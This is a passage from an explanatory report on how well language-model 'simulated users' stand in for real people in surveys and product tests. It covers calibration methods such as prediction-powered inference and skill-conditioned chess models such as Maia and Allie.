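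They applied the measure to six language models on two American surveys, and compared the models with simple statistical generators. One generator draws each answer separately from the real percentages, so a simulated respondent's answers are unrelated to one another. Another, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces how pairs of answers are correlated.

| | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
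|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Answers drawn separately | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

All six models did worse than the random mixtures. The comparison favours the generators, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they were then scored on, while the models worked from demographic details. Most of the six models were also small. Larger models, and models given more time to reason, did very slightly better than the random mixtures on the election survey, but no setting beat the copula.

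Two remedies helped only partly. Correcting the models' percentages to match the real ones lowered their scores on the World Values Survey to 1.13–1.15. Generating 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 real ones lowered the scores of the three models tested at that size to 1.09–1.13. If the trend Kumagae and Kaneko observed continued, reaching a score of 1 would take at least half a million simulated respondents.

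The models also failed in different ways. Llama-3.3-70B stayed close to typical profiles and left out unusual people, while gpt-oss-20b, on the election survey, produced combinations of answers unlike any real person's. In a product test, the first fault would hide the problems of unusual users, and the second would lead developers to fix problems nobody has. Checks on individual questions reveal neither fault. Even a check on correlations scored the random mixtures at 0.994, just below the 0.995 ceiling set by comparing halves of the human data.

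### Exaggerated differences between groups

Researchers call the loss of variety within a social group "flattening". It can make groups look more different from one another than they are. For example, two groups of equal size might have average answers to a question of 2.4 and 2.6, with a standard deviation of 0.8 inside each group. The variance between the groups is 0.01 and the variance within them is 0.64, so group membership explains 0.01/0.65, or 1.5%, of the total. If a simulation keeps both averages but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.1, group membership explains 0.01/0.02, or 50%. Someone reading the simulated answers would conclude that group membership largely determines what people think.

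Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured this share for real and simulated people, using 10 questions from an American survey and 16 from a survey of 63 countries. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulations. The study tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the larger ones were no better than the smaller ones.

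Flattening is only part of the explanation, because the models also exaggerated the differences between the groups' averages. In one case, people with different levels of education differed by less than five points in their views on government responsibility, while the simulated groups differed by 74. The exaggeration persisted when the models gave a probability for every possible answer, so it was not just a result of repeatedly choosing the most common one.

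Chen and colleagues worked out how this would affect a company deciding which group to target. With Sonnet 4.6 giving single answers, the typical gap between groups was 2.3 times the real one in the American data and 2.5 times in the international data. The simulation picked the wrong group as the most extreme in 50% of American cases and 72% of international ones.

Chen and colleagues tested individual answers against a simple baseline, a table of what real people with the same demographics usually say. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model only tied with it. On the international questions, the table scored 38.8%, and the models scored between 17.0% and 24.9% when they had to give a single answer. The models were much better at overall percentages, and when asked for probabilities, they came close to the real distribution on the American questions.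 A company that needs only the overall percentages might therefore be satisfied with a simulation that would badly mislead it about any particular group.

The exaggerations tend to follow stereotypes, as a study of musical taste shows. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models answer as 9,249 respondents to a 2012 American arts survey. After controlling for other characteristics, real women were 11 percentage points more likely than men to enjoy Broadway musicals, while the simulated gap was about 56 points. Real women were also five points more likely than men to like country music, which runs against the stereotype, and that gap almost disappeared in the simulation. The simulated respondents also liked more kinds of music than real people did. Only 19% of real respondents liked folk music, compared with 82% of those simulated by GPT-4.1.

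Ma and colleagues found small differences between groups, and white, richer and better-educated respondents were mostly the harder ones to simulate. Many researchers, though, expect simulation errors to be worst for groups that are scarce in the training text. A company therefore can't assume that a simulation is safe to rely on because its customers are well represented online.

None of these studies compared simulated beginners with simulated experts. If models treat skill as they treat politics, a simulated beginner would fail at things most beginners manage. Competence leakage has the opposite effect, making simulated beginners too capable. A company cannot know in advance which error will be larger in its own test.

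### How many simulations are there to choose from?

A researcher who builds a simulated sample has to choose a model, a prompt and several settings. Many combinations are usually defensible, and the results depend on the choice, a problem known as analytic flexibility. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) counted 252 possible simulations in a modest example. Nine models, each with either two levels of reasoning effort or four temperatures (a setting for how random the output is), gave 28 versions. Each version could be combined with three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of presenting the questions.

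Cummins used language models to simulate 85 people who had filled in two questionnaires, one about belief in a just world and one about feelings towards Black and white Americans. Among the real people, the two scores correlated at 0.26. Across the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate simulation used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 and gave 0.24. Changing only the temperature gave 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Someone who wanted to report a strong positive link, no link or a negative one could have found a reasonable-looking simulation to support it.

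Published results are open to the same doubt. Cummins repeated the part of Argyle and colleagues' original silicon sampling study that predicted one survey answer from the others. The pattern of associations in the original simulation correlated with the human one at 0.72. Of 66 alternative versions, 53 gave enough usable answers to compare, and their correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Newer models were not consistently better.

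Even the order of the options affects the answers. When Chen and colleagues reversed it, about 10% of the answers from two Claude models to the American questions changed, compared with 1% to 3% when they ran the identical prompt twice.

Part of this instability comes from the small sample of 85 people. When Cummins used half of the real participants to predict the correlation in the other half, the median error was 0.24, almost the same as the simulations' 0.26. A team would have had a poor estimate whether it used about 40 volunteers or a simulation. But the simulations that did best on this test used little or no demographic information, which is odd if they succeeded by imitating the particular people in the study.

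Trying many versions and keeping the one that best fits some human data can work, given enough human data on the same questions. In the small study it failed badly. The version that Cummins selected on half of the participants matched their correlation almost exactly (0.169 against 0.165), but gave −0.02 for the other half, where the real figure was 0.357. In the repeat of the Argyle study, with 250 people in each half, the figure for the chosen version fell only from 0.877 to 0.804.

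This evidence suggests that, among hundreds of possible simulated patients, one might have predicted the human results of the Oxford trial far better than the one Bean and colleagues used. But nobody could have identified it without the results from real people.

### The argument from novelty

That difficulty is one case of Hullman and colleagues' objection to validate-then-simulate. Researchers can check a stand-in only where human results exist, so it is least trustworthy where it would save the most work.

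The objection matters more because Cummins found little sign that a simulation that is accurate in one setting is usually accurate in the next. GPT-3.5 with full demographic details and a temperature of 1.5 performed best in the repeat of the Argyle study, but it did better than only about 27% of the alternatives on the correlation between the two questionnaires. Cummins also suggests that if researchers need human data to set up a simulation properly, they might do better to put that effort into collecting the human data they originally wanted.

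Novelty comes in degrees, though, and Hewitt and colleagues did predict unpublished experiments well. The argument is strongest when the product has changed in ways that alter what users do, such as when a chatbot that used to wait for questions begins to ask them.

Defenders of simulation can also reply that results from human studies are applied to cases nobody has checked. The participants in the Oxford trial were online recruits, paid £2.25 each, who imagined having symptoms and used chatbots that are now out of date. Applying the results to a frightened patient with a 2026 model means generalising beyond what the trial tested. Psychologists have long drawn conclusions about humanity from whichever students were available. If researchers accept such generalisations from unrepresentative people, defenders can argue, they should not reject simulations merely because they also require generalising.

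The reply is right that every study generalises, but it doesn't show that simulating people requires no bigger a leap than recruiting them. Recruits in the Oxford trial really did lack a doctor's knowledge and had to decide which symptoms to mention. Applying the findings to patients assumes that illness and worry don't too greatly change what people know or choose to mention. Relying on the simulation means assuming that a model told to lack medical knowledge will leave out the same details and misjudge the same advice as someone who does lack it, and that assumption failed in the one version tested.

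Researchers can also make human studies more realistic in stages. Bean and colleagues used written cases to limit the risk to participants, and they accept that these leave out the urgency and stress of real illness. They propose that once chatbots succeed with people on written cases, researchers should test them in increasingly realistic conditions. They want human testing of this kind to come before any public release in healthcare.

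## The case for combining simulated and human participants

A middle view is that a study can use both simulated and real participants, provided researchers use the human answers to check or correct the simulated ones. Hullman and colleagues set out this view and distinguish three strategies by when researchers use the human data. In validate-then-simulate, researchers check a simulation against people once and then use it alone on new questions. In simulate-then-validate, they try many possible studies on simulated participants and repeat only the promising ones with people. In statistical calibration, they collect human and simulated answers to the same question and use the human ones to correct the simulated average.

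The spreadsheet company could use any of these three approaches. It could compare simulated and real beginners on this year's assistant, then test next year's with simulated beginners only. It could try 30 tutorials on simulated beginners and give the best three to real ones. Or it could have 200 real beginners and 10,000 simulated ones use the same assistant, and combine the results.

### Why a past match is not enough

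Hullman and colleagues reject validate-then-simulate as a basis for firm conclusions. They rely on two conditions that Ludwig and colleagues set for using a model's answers in place of people's. The model must not have seen the test questions or similar ones in training, and its errors must not change the estimate of the quantity under study.

The condition on errors is harder to meet. Suppose simulated beginners succeed 5 percentage points too often and simulated experts 5 points too rarely. With equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is correct, but the gap between beginners and experts is 10 points too small. High accuracy does not prevent errors like this from distorting an estimate. In one demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet an estimate built on its labels was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained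 the true value only about 40% of the time. Researchers would need human answers from the new study to show that the errors are harmless in that study.

The one exception is when researchers list every case they care about in advance and test people on a random sample of the list. They can then estimate the simulation's accuracy on the rest without bias, even if the model has memorised some of the cases. A company with a fixed list of 1,000 tasks could do this. The estimate would not cover tasks outside the list.

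Simulate-then-validate is less risky because its conclusions rest on data from people. But many effects in behavioural research are small, so even a slight bias in the simulation can fill the shortlist with false leads. In one set of four simulated experiments, the model got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. Testing the shortlist on people exposes the false leads, but it can't recover a good tutorial that the simulation ranked too low to be tested.

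### Correcting the simulated average

*Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces the logic of statistical calibration to survey methods of the 1980s and 1990s, which combined data from a small sample of people with predictions for a whole population. The best-known current form of calibration is prediction-powered inference.

Suppose the company wants to know how often beginners succeed with its assistant. It simulates a large number of cases, N, each consisting of a beginner's profile and a task. For a smaller number, n, it also has the real person attempt the task. The calibrated estimate is

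estimate = average simulated result over N cases + average of (human result − simulated result) over n cases

Say the simulated beginners succeed in 60% of 10,000 cases. The 200 real beginners succeed 41% of the time, and their simulated counterparts 58%. The real beginners do 17 points worse on average, so the estimate is 60 − 17, or 43%. This is higher than the 41% the company observed because the 200 cases seem to have been slightly harder than usual, since the simulated beginners did two points worse on them than they did overall.

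The bias cancels however good or bad the simulator is. If simulated results average S in the population and human results average H, the first term has an expected value of S and the second has an expected value of H − S, so their sum has an expected value of H. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives essentially this proof in one line.

The cancellation requires S to be the same in both terms. The people must therefore be a random sample from the population that the simulated cases represent. The developers also must not have fitted the simulator to those people's answers, or it will look more accurate on them than on everyone else and the correction will be too small. Trying hundreds of prompts on the 200 beginners and keeping the best one counts as fitting.

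### How many people a simulation is worth

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With unlimited simulated cases, the variance of the estimate above is the variance of the human-minus-simulated gap, divided by n. If human and simulated results have the same variance, σ², this comes to

2σ²(1 − r) / n

where r is the correlation between individual human and simulated results. People alone give σ²/n, so adding the simulation helps only if r is above 0.5. At r = 0.2, the company would have done as well with 125 people and no simulation as with 200 people and this correction.

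The remedy is to give the simulation a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average over N cases − simulated average over n cases)

The part in brackets averages zero, so any weight fixed in advance keeps the estimate unbiased. A weight of 1 gives the earlier formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. The best weight is r times the ratio of the human standard deviation to the simulated one. In the company's example, with equal standard deviations and r = 0.5, the estimate is 41 + 0.5 × 2, or 42%.

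With the best weight and unlimited simulated cases, the variance falls to σ²(1 − r²)/n, which makes n people worth n/(1 − r²). Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive this rule for planning studies. For 200 people with a success rate of 41%, it gives:

| Correlation r | 200 people count as | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | ±6.8 points |
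| 0.2 | 208 | ±6.7 points |
| 0.5 | 267 | ±5.9 points |
| 0.85 | 721 | ±3.6 points |

Running more simulations soon adds little. At r = 0.5, the 200 people count as 253 with 1,000 simulated cases and 265 with 10,000, and can never count as more than 267. The correlation can also be lower than a simulator's accuracy suggests. If 40% of beginners succeed and the simulator correctly predicts 70% of both successes and failures, r is only about 0.39 and the 200 people count as 237.

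*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives a much more optimistic calculation. It treats simulated answers as additional participants, so going from 100 human answers to 1,000 simulated ones raises the chance of detecting a small effect from about 52% to over 99.9%. But this works only if the effect is the same size in simulated answers as in human ones. More simulated answers reduce chance error but not bias, so with enough of them, the bias will show up as a statistically significant effect.

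If the company wants to compare two assistants by having each beginner use both, r has to be calculated from the differences between each beginner's two results. Chen, Guo and Li show that the simulator needs to predict how much better each person does with one assistant than with the other. A simulator might predict very well who succeeds in general but fail to predict who benefits from switching assistants.

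### Which correlation counts

Hewitt and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects across experiments. The r in the formula is a correlation across individual cases, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose 80% of beginners succeed at an easy task and 20% at a hard one. If a simulator predicted both percentages correctly but couldn't predict which individuals would succeed, its results would correlate perfectly with people's across tasks. Within either task, r would be zero and the simulator would add nothing.

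The simulator could still help estimate the average over a mix of tasks. If each person attempts one task chosen at random from a set that is half easy and half hard, r is 0.6, and 200 people give about as precise an estimate as 312 would without the simulator. The company could get the same gain by giving each task to equal numbers of people, so the simulator is useful here mainly if there are too many tasks to do that.

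The average correlation of about 0.20 for digital twins, mentioned earlier, comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of its kind. The paper compares how 1,784 people and their twins answered new questions in 19 studies, covering 164 outcomes. Twins given only demographic details averaged 0.145, and the best set-up tested reached 0.232. At a correlation of 0.232, adding twins to a study of 200 people makes it about as precise as a study of 211 people without twins.

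Correlations were much higher for some outcomes. On one measure of how far people felt they lacked control, the full twins had a correlation of 0.555, compared with 0.105 for twins with only demographics, though the full twins' answers were hardly any closer to people's on average. The higher correlation is still a real improvement for calibration, because the correction removes constant errors, such as a twin always answering one point too high. Correlations also tended to be higher for questions about cognition and about how people interact with technology, which is mildly encouraging for tests of AI systems.

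Actual gains from calibration have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which David Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined estimate was at most as precise as one based on 11,275 human decisions alone, which implies an r of about 0.35.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the method on one question about diet and two about opinions, with 100 human answers to each. The simulations alone were wrong by an average of 35% to 86%, depending on how the researchers built them. Correction with the best weight cut this error to between 3% and 5%, and at best made the estimates as precise as 114 human answers alone would have. Correction with a weight of 1 made every estimate less precise than using the 100 human answers alone. The four language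 models were small, so stronger ones might do better.

The company also has to estimate the best weight from its human sample, which reduces precision somewhat. Mani and colleagues calculate that for normally distributed data, the weighted estimate from a sample of n people is more precise than the estimate from those people alone only if r exceeds 1/√(n − 2). At r = 0.2, the company needs more than 27 people. Using the same people to choose the weight and to calculate the estimate also tends to make the calculated margin of error too small. Splitting the sample avoids this, but the company then needs more than 54 people.

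### Trust, Correct or Walk Away

Samples of human participants are seldom random. Frustrated beginners may abandon the study, so the company would correct its simulation using only the results of the more patient ones. If it has recorded the traits that affect who drops out, such as age or earlier experience, it can give more weight to the remaining participants who resemble those who left. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) combines such weights with simulated ratings to evaluate AI systems when the human raters differ from the population of interest.

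Weighting can't correct for people dropping out because of the result itself. Tigre and Souto showed this by hiding some of the answers in a real election survey. When the chance of an answer being missing depended on recorded details, their corrected estimates were almost exactly right. When it depended on the answer itself, the estimates were off by more than five points on a 100-point scale, and the 95% confidence intervals almost never contained the true value.

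Tigre and Souto therefore propose a procedure for deciding what to do with a simulated consumer panel. It goes from the cheapest check to the most expensive:

1. Compare the simulated profiles with the company's customers. Weight the profiles to match the customers, and walk away if the weighted panel is worth less than 1% of its original size.
2. Run the panel on at least two language models and compare how they rank the customer segments. Walk away if the rank correlation is below 0.5.
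3. Survey a small sample of real customers. In each segment, calculate the slope of real answers on simulated ones, which is ideally 1. A slope between 0.5 and 1.5 supports trusting the panel, and a reversed sign means walking away.
4. Check whether the company has a record of everyone it invited to the survey, including those who did not reply. Correction is possible only with such a record.

A company can decide segment by segment how much to rely on a simulated panel. In Tigre and Souto's invented example of a new cleaning product, the company trusts the panel for young urban women (slope 1.12), corrects it for suburban men aged 35 to 44 (0.73) and relies on its survey instead for rural women over 55 (0.48). A company testing an AI assistant could use skill levels as the segments, if it measured the skill of the people in its sample.

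The first two checks need no human answers, but they can only rule a panel out. Trusting a panel always requires human evidence, and that trust extends only to one family of questions and one version of the model. The same twins can pass one test and fail another. Tigre and Souto found a correlation of 0.86 between people and their twins on buying groceries at given prices, but about 0.39 on a well-known reasoning error.

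Tigre and Souto classify any slope outside the range as Walk Away in their text, but as Correct in their summary table unless the sign is reversed. A constant error also doesn't affect the slope. A panel that overstates every answer by 20 points still has a slope of 1, so a company that needs the level to be right must also compare the averages.

Their earlier correction appeared to remove up to 99.5% of the error, but they later found that its adjustment for the model's errors cancelled out of the formula and that most of the improvement came from the human answers. A corrected estimate should therefore be compared with an estimate from the same people's answers alone, since improving on the raw simulation is easy.

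### Objections from both sides

People who prefer human participants can object that the gain is too small to bother with. At the correlation typical of digital twins, simulation adds the equivalent of eight people to a sample of 200. Eight more people would cost £18 at the Oxford trial's rate of £2.25 each. Hullman and colleagues also caution that enough human data to measure the simulation's bias reliably may already be enough to answer the research question. Combining simulated and human participants makes more sense when each human participant is expensive, as with doctors or security experts.

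Correcting the overall average can also make the estimate for a subgroup worse. When Krsteski and colleagues applied the same correction to everyone's predicted diet, the error fell for six of the seven groups they examined but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. A company that corrects its average over all users may get a worse estimate for beginners.

Those who hope to replace human participants raise a different objection, that calibration requires human answers to every new question. Calibration also doesn't help with people whom researchers cannot recruit. Researchers could reuse a correction from similar questions, but Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) show in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* that a shared correction is biased whenever the model's errors differ between questions.

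Related questions can still help a little. Emmenegger and colleagues use them to learn how the model's scores relate to human ones, then make the final correction with human answers to the question at hand. In large samples, this improves on the ordinary weighted estimate only if the relationship is curved, because the weight already accounts for a straight-line one. The method narrowed the margins of error in their study of whether chatbots change their answers about elections according to the user's politics.

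Better models could raise r, but people's own inconsistency limits how far. If a simulator captured all of the 61% of variation that Ahn and colleagues found to be stable over time, 200 people would count as about 515. Their language model captured 5%, so 200 people count as 211.

### Why conversations are harder to calibrate

*KnowSim* (2026) points out that conversations are a difficult basis for comparing assistants because each user message depends on the assistant's last reply. The company can still apply the calibrated estimate by treating each whole session as one case and whether it succeeded as the result. The correction will be valid for the assistant that the people used. A new version replies differently and leads users into different situations. This may change the simulator's error, so the company needs new human sessions.

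Errors also build up over a conversation. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, give the example of an assistant that proposes a badly flawed edit to a document. A real user would reject it, but a simulated user may accept it with a compliment, and from then on the two conversations have little in common. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting difference between simulated and real scores. If every turn earns a score and the simulator's error is the same size, δ, at every turn, the limit is proportional to

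δ × H(H + 1)/2

where H is the number of turns. This gives 3δ for two turns and 55δ for ten, because an early error affects every later turn. It is a worst case, and a real user may well steer a conversation back on course. If only the final outcome counts, the same reasoning gives a limit that grows in proportion to the number of turns.

Skill labels cause a further problem if developers take them from old conversations. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that recommends one of two products at random. Customers buy the good one 80% of the time and the bad one 20% of the time, so half of all conversations end in a purchase. Developers label each conversation by whether the customer bought the product, and train a simulator on the labels. They then test a new assistant that always recommends the good product. Real customers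 would buy 80% of the time, but the simulated ones still buy 50% of the time, because the mix of labels comes from the old assistant, which recommended the bad product half the time.

The label "beginner" could cause the same problem. If developers apply it to users who struggled in the logs, some of those users will be competent people whom the old assistant confused, and the simulator will keep imitating their confusion even when the new assistant is clear. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend labels that describe users before the conversation starts, such as the result of a short skills test. Alternatively, the simulator can update the user's state at each turn, using only what has happened so far.

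Some developers try to fit simulators directly to the outcomes of conversations. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) finds that existing simulators do not match the success rates and failures of real users with the same agent. Its method learns from recorded sessions how to instruct a simulator, and it reproduced real success rates more faithfully than other persona-based methods. The same simulators, fitted mostly to customer support, also worked for maths tutoring and document writing. A better simulator of this kind could raise r, but the company would still need people to use the new assistant to calculate the correction.

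## Can a game-playing model be set to a human skill level?

Chess offers the best conditions for building a skill-conditioned stand-in. Regular online players have ratings that show who is a beginner. Lichess, a free chess site whose users have played over a billion games, publishes the moves, the players' ratings and the time left on each clock. Chess programs far stronger than any human can grade every move. The spreadsheet company has nothing comparable for its users, so it should treat the chess results as roughly the best it could hope for.

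### From nine networks to one

The usual way to weaken a chess program is to limit how many moves ahead it searches. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 such versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, to see how often each chose the move a person had played. The versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and all of them matched strong players better than weak ones. Even for weak players, the strongest versions usually predicted moves best.

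Maia learned from human games instead. Its developers built it in three steps:

1. Sort Lichess games into nine bands by rating, from 1,100 to 1,900, keeping only games between two players in the same band.
2. For each band, train a neural network on 12 million games to predict the next move.
3. To predict a move, take the one to which the network gives the highest probability, with no search.

Each of the nine networks predicted moves most accurately for players at or near the rating band it was trained on. The network trained on 1,900-rated players matched 52.9% of their moves, but only 46% of the moves of 1,100-rated players.

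Strong programs search through many possible continuations before they choose a move. Maia doesn't search, and this makes it better at predicting people. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg let it play out just ten continuations, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. A likely reason is that search exposes the flaw in a tempting move, and players at these levels often miss that flaw.

Nine separate networks can give inconsistent predictions. In the same position, the network for one rating band may predict the right move, the next a terrible mistake, and the one after that the right move again, although people improve more steadily. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one. Its first part processes the board in the same way for every player. Its attention layers then use both players' ratings to determine how much weight each feature of the position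 receives. This "skill-aware attention" lets the same analysis of the board lead to different moves at different ratings.

Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct move rose with every step up in rating in 1% of positions with the nine networks and in 27% with Maia-2. Without this consistency, some of the difference a company finds between simulated beginners and simulated intermediates would come from accidents of training. Maia-2 also separates the effects of the player's rating and the opponent's. Changing the player's rating altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's altered it in at most 6%.

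Maia-2 still sorts players into 11 bands. Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chessformer*, accepts any rating. During training it learns two lists of 128 numbers, a "weak" vector that stands for a rating of 0 and a "strong" vector that stands for 5,000. The input for a player with rating k is a blend of the two:

e_k = γ × e_weak + (1 − γ) × e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

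For a player rated 1,500, γ is 0.7, so the input is 70% weak and 30% strong. At 1,600, it is 68% weak and 32% strong. The network receives one blend per player, attached to its description of each of the board's 64 squares.

The blend comes from Allie, an earlier model that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. Giving each exact rating its own label would have left few games per label and would not have shown the model that 1,500 is much closer to 1,505 than to 2,000.

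Although the rating input moves along a straight line, changing it shifts where in the network a move is computed. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) raised Maia-3's rating input from 700 to 2,500 without changing the network. At each setting, Litman switched off the 128 attention components one at a time to measure how much each contributed to a move. As the rating rose, the average depth of these contributions in the eight-layer network increased by 0.5 to 0.9 of a layer for forks, which attack two pieces at once, and by 0.2 to 0.3 of a layer for blunders (serious mistakes). A lower setting therefore does more than add random errors to an expert's choice at the last step.

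### How often the models predict the right move

Researchers have tested all these models on the same 884,049 positions, taken from fast "blitz" games on Lichess in 2022. For the original Maia, they used whichever of the nine networks was closest to the player's rating.

| Model | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Allie without search | 55.7% |
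| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Some of the progress comes from factors other than better modelling of skill. Maia-2 was trained on slower games than those in this test and receives only the current position. A small version of Maia-3 scored 54.0% with only the current position and 55.4% when it also received the previous seven positions.

GPT-3.5, a general language model, matched human moves more often than Maia-2, even though the prompt that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues used named the players as Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, two world champions, with ratings of 2,900 and 2,800. A model can match many human moves without correct information about the players' skill, because many positions have an obvious move that almost everyone plays. High accuracy is therefore not enough to show skill conditioning; the accuracy has to peak at the right rating, as it did for the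 original Maia.

The highest possible score is well below 100%, so Maia-3's 57.1% is closer to the maximum than it may look. Maia Chess, the project's website, points out that even the same person might play a different move on seeing a position twice. If 45% of players choose the most popular move in a position, a model that names one move can't be right more than 45% of the time there. The highest possible score for the whole test is the average, over all positions, of the percentage of players who choose the most popular move. Nobody can calculate it directly, because most positions occur in only one game.

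Monroe and colleagues offer indirect evidence about how accurate these predictions can get. Making the network larger improved its predictions several times as much for strong players as for weak ones. For players of low and middling skill, accuracy seemed to level off at around 50%. They conclude that weak players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, while strong players' moves are consistent but hard to work out. If so, a stand-in for a novice may already be about as accurate as it can be. However, including earlier positions helped most with weak players, probably because they reveal something about the particular person, so other kinds of information might raise the limit further.

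### Why the most popular move is too good

A model can predict the moves of 1,100-rated players well and still play much better than they do. The Maia network trained on their games plays as a bot on Lichess, which has listed its ratings as 1,432 in blitz, 1,513 in the slower rapid games and 1,582 in classical games, which are the slowest. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,513 should score more than 90 points in 100 games against players rated 1,100. That gap is too large to ignore, although a bot's rating depends partly on who chooses to play it.

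Maia's developers noticed that every version played above the level of its training data. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares the weakest version to a committee of 1,100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the good move and 20% choose each of three different blunders. A model that always chooses the most popular move will play the good move every time, although 60% of the people it represents blunder. In ten positions like this, an average player would blunder six times and the model would not blunder at all.

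Move-matching accuracy does not reveal the problem, and it even favours the model that plays too well. Compare two ways of choosing a move in this position:

| Method | Plays the good move | Matches a random player's move |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the most popular move | 100% | 40% |
| Choose each move as often as players do | 40% | 28% |

The second figure, 28%, is the chance that two independent draws from the same players agree (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²). The second method reproduces the players' skill exactly but scores 12 points lower on move-matching accuracy, the standard measure. A developer who picks the model or setting with the highest move-matching accuracy may therefore be picking a worse stand-in.

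Choosing the most popular move can also make a model play worse than the people it imitates. If 40% of players make the same blunder and the rest split evenly between two good moves, the model will blunder every time. In both cases, the model always succeeds or always fails where people's results are mixed, much as the ten simulated patients in the Oxford rerun usually all passed or all failed.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove when a model can outperform everyone it learned from. Suppose that k players, equally represented in the data, choose moves with probabilities f₁ to f_k. A model that fits the data perfectly learns their average:

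f = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_k) / k

If the model draws its moves from these probabilities, the expected quality of its play is the average of the players', so it can't be better than the best of them. This changes when developers lower the temperature, which makes the model choose its most probable move more often. At a temperature near zero it almost always plays that move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

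Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained chess models only on games between players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with rating limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at around 1,500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Compared with ordinary sampling, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

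A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not play better than they did. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that these players' choices were too similar, and found less variety in their moves in common positions. A vote cancels out mistakes only when people make different ones. In the earlier example, if the 60% of players who went wrong had all made the same mistake, that mistake would have won the vote.

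Lower temperatures also improved the answers of several language models on a reading-comprehension test, so the effect is not limited to chess. Developers may set a simulated user's temperature to zero to make tests repeatable, but this could make a simulated beginner act like the majority vote of many beginners, which would rarely make an unusual mistake. Running the simulation many times at a normal temperature would preserve more of the variety, if the model has learned the right probabilities.

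### Testing the level in games against people

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues measured playing level directly by putting several versions of Allie and the original Maia on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 blitz games against them. Most of the versions adjusted to the opponent's rating, so those versions should have scored about 50% against opponents of any rating.

To measure how far a model missed this target, they grouped opponents into 200-point bands and calculated the rating implied by the model's score in each band. For example, scoring 75% against opponents with an average rating of 1,500 implies a rating of 1,693, so the calibration error is 193 points.

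| Model | Average error | Largest error | Level against 1,100-rated players | Level against 2,500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 336 | 1,251 | 2,138 |
| Allie, sampling without search | 127 | 351 | 1,134 | 2,136 |
| Allie, fixed amount of search | 80 | 166 | 1,180 | 2,318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1,196 | 2,528 |

Without search, both models were roughly even with players rated below 2,100, but against players above 2,400, Allie scored only 11.1% and Maia 12.5%. Another version of Allie always used a setting of 2,500 and played its top move, which should have given it the benefit of the majority vote, but it still lost 75% of its games against players above 2,400.

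Strong players calculate several moves ahead, and a network that imitates them without search sometimes loses a piece in a way they would not. One careless move in 40 lowers move-matching accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, but it can lose the game. Similarly, a simulated expert in software testing might copy most of an expert's actions and still fail the task because of one mistake that no expert would make.

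Allie's adaptive search works as follows:

1. The network predicts how many seconds a person would think about the position.
2. The program plays out a number of continuations proportional to that time, averaging 50 per move.
3. It judges the continuations with a network that learned from the results of human games which positions tend to win.
4. It favours moves that lead to good positions, with a penalty for departing from what people usually play.

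In the limit, steps 3 and 4 choose the move probabilities π that maximise

Σ Q(a) × π(a) − λ × D(π, p)

where Q(a) is the estimated value of move a, p is the network's prediction of human play, D measures how far π is from p, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty keeps the search from drifting away from human play, which may be why it did not harm Allie's predictions as it had Maia's. Allie's move-matching accuracy rose slightly, from 55.7% to 55.9%.

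Allie's average error of 49 points with search is impressive, but search helped only where players were strong. Against opponents rated 1,100, Allie played at 1,134 without search and at 1,196 with it. Sampling from the imitation model alone was therefore better for simulating a novice, even though its average error over the whole range was much larger. For a company that needs simulated beginners, the relevant figure is a model's error at that level rather than its overall average.

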